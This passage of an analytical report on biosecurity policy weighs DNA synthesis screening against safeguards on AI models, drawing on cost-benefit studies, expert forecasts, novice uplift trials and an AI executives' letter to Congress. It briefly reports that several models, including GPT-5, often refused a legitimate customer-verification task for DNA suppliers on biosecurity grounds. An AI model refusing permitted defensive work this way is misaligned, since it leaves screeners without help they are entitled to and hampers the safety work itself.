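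A good ratio does not by itself lead to a budget or a law. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked about the study, the minister replied in February 2026 that the government was monitoring its voluntary guidance. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reports that by August, Britain was planning tighter controls on AI in gene-making technology.

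RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) adapts the British model to compare three policies with current practice. It uses 1,000 simulations with different values for more than 200 uncertain inputs. The table gives ten-year averages, and the returns per €1 are calculated from them.

| Policy | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Return per €1 | Attacks stopped |
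|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | €38 million | €180 million | €4.70 | 1% |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €6.60 | 6% |
| Mandatory for everyone | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €6.20 | 35% |

The funding condition gives the highest return per euro, but its lead over the mandatory rule is much too small to rely on. The mandatory rule gives a far larger net benefit, about €3.5 billion a year compared with €780 million. (The €4.6 billion in the study's summary is the estimate for 2036, not the average.) A defender who ranked policies by return per euro would choose only the funding condition, even though the extra €520 million for the mandatory rule also returns about €6 per euro.

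The mandatory rule's average net benefit is very uncertain, ranging from a loss of €0.4 billion to a gain of €14 billion in 90% of the simulations. The most important input is the chance of a biological event on the scale of COVID-19, which RAND Europe sets at 1% to 1.5% for 2027, partly from expert forecasts. The rule would still break even in 2036 if that chance were 0.06%, and this wide margin for error is more persuasive than the central estimate. Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the study, also funds work on DNA screening.

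Nearly half of the benefit comes from preventing accidents, mostly in laboratories without approval to handle dangerous pathogens. If only deliberate attacks are counted, the mandatory rule returns about €3.50 per euro, so it would still be worthwhile on the central estimate. It may not be the best use of a limited budget, however. Both studies compare screening with current practice, so a defender choosing between screening and, say, better safeguards on AI models would need a similar estimate for those safeguards.

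### How quickly a known cost can change

In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) cite British estimates that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, compared with £0.53 for screening the sequence. They tested whether AI could make these customer checks cheaper. Five language models gathered information on 41 researchers from around the world, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The models checked each person's institution, email address and sanctions status, and looked for related research.

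The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, decided correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for humans. A check cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 without. About $1.08 of the $1.18 paid for a person to review the result and decide on the order, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the total, but making that decision faster would.

The human comparison came from two of the paper's co-authors, who had worked on screening tools but had no special training for the task, so professional screeners might do better. The cost figures exclude setting up the system and any later correspondence with the customer. All the researchers screened had a public record, which students and technicians often lack. There would still be a saving if the estimate were off by a good deal, but a supplier shouldn't expect its whole screening bill to fall by nine-tenths. The models date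 from before November 2025, so newer ones may well gather the information better.

Published costs for a customer check vary widely even without AI. RAND Europe assumes €100 per flagged order and adds that some companies report $20. An interdiction model that uses either figure as a known, fixed cost could rule out a plan that a supplier can afford.

One defender's safeguards can also make another's more expensive. Acelas and colleagues had to exclude several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused the screening task on biosecurity grounds. A model-level safeguard against biological misuse was interfering with a downstream one. Giving verified DNA suppliers special access would probably fix this cheaply, but a standard interdiction model can't represent the problem because it treats each safeguard's cost as fixed and separate.

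### Costs to legitimate users

The budget in an interdiction model covers what the defender spends. It usually leaves out what honest people lose through delays, paperwork and wrong refusals. For DNA screening these losses are larger than the defenders' own spending. RAND Europe's yearly averages for the mandatory rule are:

| Who bears the cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Suppliers, for screening | €270 million |
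| EU and national authorities | about €18 million |
| Researchers, for compliance | €69 million |
| Research delayed, abandoned or moved abroad | €310 million |

A budget limit that counted only the costs to suppliers and authorities would leave out the last two rows, which make up about 57% of the total cost of screening. Suppliers may also pass some of their own costs on to customers.

Few of these losses come from suppliers refusing orders. RAND Europe expects suppliers facing legal penalties to become more cautious and mistakenly reject between 0.01% and 0.11% of orders, compared with less than 0.001% now. It expects a larger effect from researchers who order less or move their work elsewhere, which would reduce orders by 0.6%. Each lost order costs the EU an estimated €1,000. The rule would fail the cost-benefit test if more than 11% of current research stopped or left.

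Better rules could lower these costs without weakening the safeguard. Hovde and colleagues interviewed suppliers and scientists, and nearly all said the biggest cost was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. Scientists could not tell which sequences a company would flag or what documents would clear an order, and sorting this out took staff time and delayed their work. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* describes a US recommendation that customers declare sequences of concern and prove their legitimacy when they order, which spares the supplier some follow-up.

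The burden also falls unevenly. Acelas and colleagues warn that customers with little public record face longer reviews. These include early-career scientists, new companies and researchers at institutions with little online presence, particularly in poorer countries. An average cost per order does not show this difference, so a screening system could look cheap while shutting out some of these customers.

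An analyst can account for the burden on users by setting a second limit on the total burden, or by adding the burden to the cost of each safeguard. Suppose two safeguards each cost the defender 5 units. The first prevents 30 units of harm and places a burden of 20 on users, while the second prevents 20 and places a burden of 1. A defender who has 5 units to spend and ignores the burden on users chooses the first. Subtracting both the spending and the burden from the harm prevented gives a net benefit of 5 for the first and 14 for the second.

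## Studies and arguments that compare the stages

No published study appears to compare the net benefits of DNA screening and a stronger safeguard on an AI model on the same scale, which a defender would want when choosing between them. The closest substitutes are a survey in which experts judged safeguards at both stages, a ranking of biosecurity options, and a long-running argument about where to start.

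### A survey of experts

The survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then did so again under different assumptions about AI and safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

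| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Developers of frontier models would have to keep the weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would have to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Little of this is in place as of December 2026. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and the new US screening policy binds only buyers with federal funding.

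In the influenza scenario, AI multiplies the original 0.3% risk by about 4.2, so perfect safeguards on every AI model would remove 76% of the total risk. The median expert expected the actual package of measures, which includes screening, to remove 68%.

The institute's summary gives only a combined figure for the two measures, but a defender who can adopt only one needs to know how much each contributes. Many different splits would produce the same combined figure. If AI safeguards remove only risk that AI adds, and screening removes the same share of the remaining risk, whatever its source, each row of this table ends at 0.4% with both measures in place.

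| Share of AI's added risk that AI safeguards remove | Risk with AI safeguards alone | Share of remaining risk that screening removes | Risk with screening alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 68% | 0.40% |
| 50% | 0.78% | 48% | 0.65% |
| 75% | 0.54% | 26% | 0.93% |
| 89% | 0.40% | 0% | 1.25% |

Screening is the better single measure if AI safeguards remove half of the added risk, but AI safeguards are better if they remove three-quarters. The combined figure is a reason to do both, but it doesn't show which a defender should do first.

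The numbers are also judgements about an event too rare to check against past experience, and most respondents underestimated how quickly AI would improve. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 tests by the non-profit SecureBio had shown that OpenAI's o3 already did.

TIME took this to mean, in its headline, that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The survey partly supports that reading, because the 1.5% was a forecast for 2028 assuming AI reached this level in early 2026. But the forecast is a rough judgement by people who mostly thought AI was years from passing the test. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, said more cautiously that near-term AI could meaningfully raise the risk.

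### What a laboratory trial changed

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, a researcher on the trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier writes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into results in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 novices with large language models (LLMs) completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The clearest sign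 of help was in growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 80% succeeded at this with LLMs and 63% without them. But this was one of several comparisons, and the others showed no significant difference.

The trial's organisers gave participants all the materials, so the results don't measure how hard those materials are to obtain. Some of the AI models also had their biosecurity safeguards switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the weak results.

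AI helped much more in a trial that involved only computer work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. Together, the two trials suggest that the AI models of the time helped far more with computer work than with hands-on work. If that is still true, AI adds less to the total risk than test scores imply, and the case for safeguards on materials is stronger. But newer models may be better at coaching someone through hands-on work, and no published trial of comparable size appears to have tested this.

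The Forecasting Research Institute used the bench trial to check its forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out. The table gives the median predictions.

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
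| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, though the groups are small and their order could be partly luck. Forecasters in the earlier survey had expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, while these forecasters overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Expert forecasts therefore don't seem to err consistently in one direction, so simply raising or lowering every estimate wouldn't correct them.

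Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell modestly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasters agreed with each other much more than before. These figures do not directly update those from July 2025, because the panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

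Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate outbreak risk if a future trial found that 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it. The median forecast roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

One explanation is that novices account for only a third of the original 0.3%. The rest would come from accidents, which the question included, and from people who need no help. If 25% of novices succeed, their 0.1% is multiplied by five, and adding the other 0.2% gives a total of 0.7%. If half succeed, the same calculation gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. On this reading, perfect AI safeguards would remove 57% of the risk in the 25% case, compared with 76% in the earlier survey's influenza scenario. A downstream measure that removed 60% of the risk from every source would therefore do better than perfect AI safeguards in the 25% case but worse in the influenza scenario.

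The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026. This forecast is only weakly reassuring because the earlier panel badly misjudged AI's progress.

### Ranking options by feasibility and impact

Another way to compare stages is to score each possible measure. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, collected proposals from earlier reports, most of which had considered only one or a few options. They arranged the proposals by the step each would interrupt and judged how feasible and how effective each was likely to be. They then chose seven strategies, made up of twelve individual measures, as priorities for development. Sorted by stage, these are:

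| Stage | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Model | Making models unlearn dangerous information, or removing it (five measures) |
| Deployment | Classifiers on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools; rewards for people who report safety flaws |
| Downstream | Enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment; checking metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis; better disease surveillance and tracing of an attack's source |
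| More than one stage | AI agents for biosecurity |

(Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences, instead of ordinary text.)

The list covers every stage, and Dettman and colleagues present it as a layered defence. But it is mainly a guide to what researchers should work on next, and a method can deserve research funding long before anyone should rely on it. Five of the twelve measures concern removing knowledge from models, which Google DeepMind calls ideal but technically elusive.

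Scoring each measure separately also leaves out how the measures affect each other. For example, if two suppliers are equally good, screening by one achieves nothing unless the other screens too, so a ranking by individual impact would put both measures at the bottom.

IFP reviewed more than 200 intervention points and singled out synthetic DNA, whereas Dettman and colleagues spread the priorities in their research agenda widely. This may be partly because IFP was looking for the best place to concentrate effort now, while a research agenda has more reason to keep several options open.

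### The case for starting downstream

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. Their central reason is that more context is available there. An email service can check who sent a persuasive message, how many people received it and where its links lead, but the model that wrote it usually doesn't have this information. Anderljung and Hazell also gave lack of context as the reason early-stage restrictions are poorly targeted.

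This argument is very persuasive for fraud, since most fraud in the FBI's figures had no recorded connection with AI. Some specialists extend it to biology. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on AI and biological risk, suggests that the most effective solution may be to control access to materials through DNA screening rather than to regulate AI. The same expert expects any strategy to have gaps and to reduce the risk, not eliminate it.

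Defenders of earlier safeguards can reply that the provider of a hosted model has more information than the model does. The provider can see an account's history, check who the customer is and notice patterns across many requests that look harmless individually. Downstream defenders may also notice a threat too late, since a successful biological attack could do enormous damage before anyone learned from it. Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions on capabilities in cases like this.

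The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they usually have different harms in mind. The evidence for starting downstream is strongest for common crimes that involve a payment. For rare catastrophes, the case for starting downstream depends on whether one of the materials is a true chokepoint, and specialists still argue about how much of a chokepoint synthetic DNA is.

### Adapting as capabilities spread

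Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems exist, and who can use them, becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced models. They add that such controls block beneficial uses. They conclude that society should prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway, while using restrictions to delay that spread where possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how much time matters. Suppose defenders need 24 months to prepare for a new capability, and open-weight models match it 6 months after a closed model first shows it. If preparation begins when the closed model appears, people are exposed for 18 months. Restricting the capability for two more months would reduce this to 16 months, and starting to prepare a year earlier, based on a forecast, would reduce it to 6.

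Early preparation only works if defenders prepare for the right thing, and the experts in the 2025 survey misjudged the timing of an important milestone by five years or more. Preparation also needs people to carry it out, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws in Project Glasswing showed. Restriction is still not a lasting alternative, because it depends on every capable developer taking part. These problems suggest spending on adaptation before a crisis and choosing measures useful against several possible threats.

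### Layers at every stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* favours defence in depth, which means layering imperfect safeguards. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that no single measure is enough. It describes safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as "two critical choke points". AI models are a choke point only while an adversary has no good substitute for the models that have safeguards.

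Layering safeguards across stages is a good hedge against not knowing how much of the risk comes from AI only under certain conditions, because a defender with a fixed budget can add a layer only by spending less on the others. Suppose the risk without AI is 20 units, and AI raises it to either 80 or 25. Spending the whole budget on AI safeguards would remove 80% of the risk AI adds, while spending it all on screening would remove 40% of the total risk. The table shows the risk that remains.

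| Use of the budget | AI raises risk to 80 | AI raises risk to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All on AI safeguards | 32 | 21 |
| All on screening | 48 | 15 |
| Half on each, if half the money buys half the effect | 44.8 | 18.4 |
| Half on each, if half the money buys three-quarters of the effect | 30.8 | 15.4 |

If the effect is proportional to spending, dividing the budget is a mediocre choice in both cases. But if the first part of the money produces most of the effect, dividing it is the best choice in one case and nearly the best in the other. This is plausible for many safeguards, since a basic filter or identity check probably stops careless adversaries cheaply and each further improvement costs more.

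Defending every stage is a sound final goal but a risky rule for dividing a small budget, because some measures are of little use until they are nearly complete. In IFP's model, DNA screening gives little protection at low coverage, so a government that funded screening halfway might get much less than half of the benefit.

### Resilience to the harm itself

Measures that reduce the damage from a successful attack avoid the problem of substitute routes. Faster outbreak detection, for example, helps against a pathogen however the adversary obtained the knowledge and the DNA. In the formula N × P × h, such measures lower h. Gigi Gronvall argues for them because they also help when there is no adversary.

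An August 2026 paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center includes outbreak response in its plan but doesn't treat it as a replacement for earlier safeguards. Licensed private auditors would enforce safeguards in frontier models, judged against safety outcomes that the government defines. The plan would also require screening of all synthetic DNA and RNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a sequence), including private ones, and require suppliers to report customers who fail a legitimacy check.

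There are good reasons to combine resilience with earlier safeguards. Earlier safeguards have to cover the years before vaccines and protective equipment are ready. Resilience also limits a disaster without preventing it, and a measure that halves the deaths from an epidemic still leaves many. The main advantage of resilience is that its value doesn't depend on guessing the adversary's route correctly. The less confident a defender is about the possible routes, the larger the share of the budget that should go to resilience.

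### The AI companies' letter to Congress

In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public letter supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis, a safeguard outside their own industry. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and list of signatories. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with IFP.

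The letter's signatories ask Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA or synthesis machines to check requested sequences, verify customers, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got through. They call the evidence on present-day biological threats from AI "genuinely mixed", but argue that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have held people back. They say the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

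The last claim is well founded because screening also addresses the risk that existed before AI. Kapoor also signed the letter, as did several biologists and former national security officials. The request for records is sensible too, because partial screening deters people only if a failed order can have consequences.

The AI executives were nevertheless asking for a duty that would fall on others. The signatories argue that screening is urgent partly because AI is making misuse easier, but in the letter the executives don't commit to safeguards on their own models or offer to help pay for screening. If legislators came to regard DNA screening as the answer to biological misuse, they might feel less pressure to regulate AI models. None of this weakens the case for screening, but it is a reason not to treat the letter as evidence that screening should come before AI safeguards, a comparison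 the signatories don't make.

Executives of some companies that would have to comply, including the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Their support is more telling than the AI companies', though they also have an interest. The letter notes that many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, and a mandate would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Such a rule might hurt small suppliers most, but Hovde and colleagues point out that several screening tools are free.

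The largest burden may fall on research, which RAND Europe estimates would bear more than half the cost of a mandatory EU rule. Many academic biologists signed the letter, so some of the people affected accept that burden.

Much of the case for screening also comes from a small group of people who work together, so its supporters may not be independent. The co-founders of Sentinel Bio signed the letter, and their organisation helped to fund RAND Europe's cost-benefit study and the laboratory trial. IFP, which helped organise the letter, had published the co-founders' strategy. Funding doesn't make a result wrong, and the trial's main finding was inconvenient for anyone warning about AI.

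Three weeks after the letter appeared, US Senator Ossoff (2026) cited it when writing to the White House science office about AI and the synthetic DNA trade. Another signatory argued in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, that a mandate without audits or penalties would amount to a voluntary guideline. The letter mentions neither audits nor penalties, which may have made it easier for so many different people to sign. Congress is left to settle enforcement, which suppliers are most likely to resist and on which the policy's effect largely depends.
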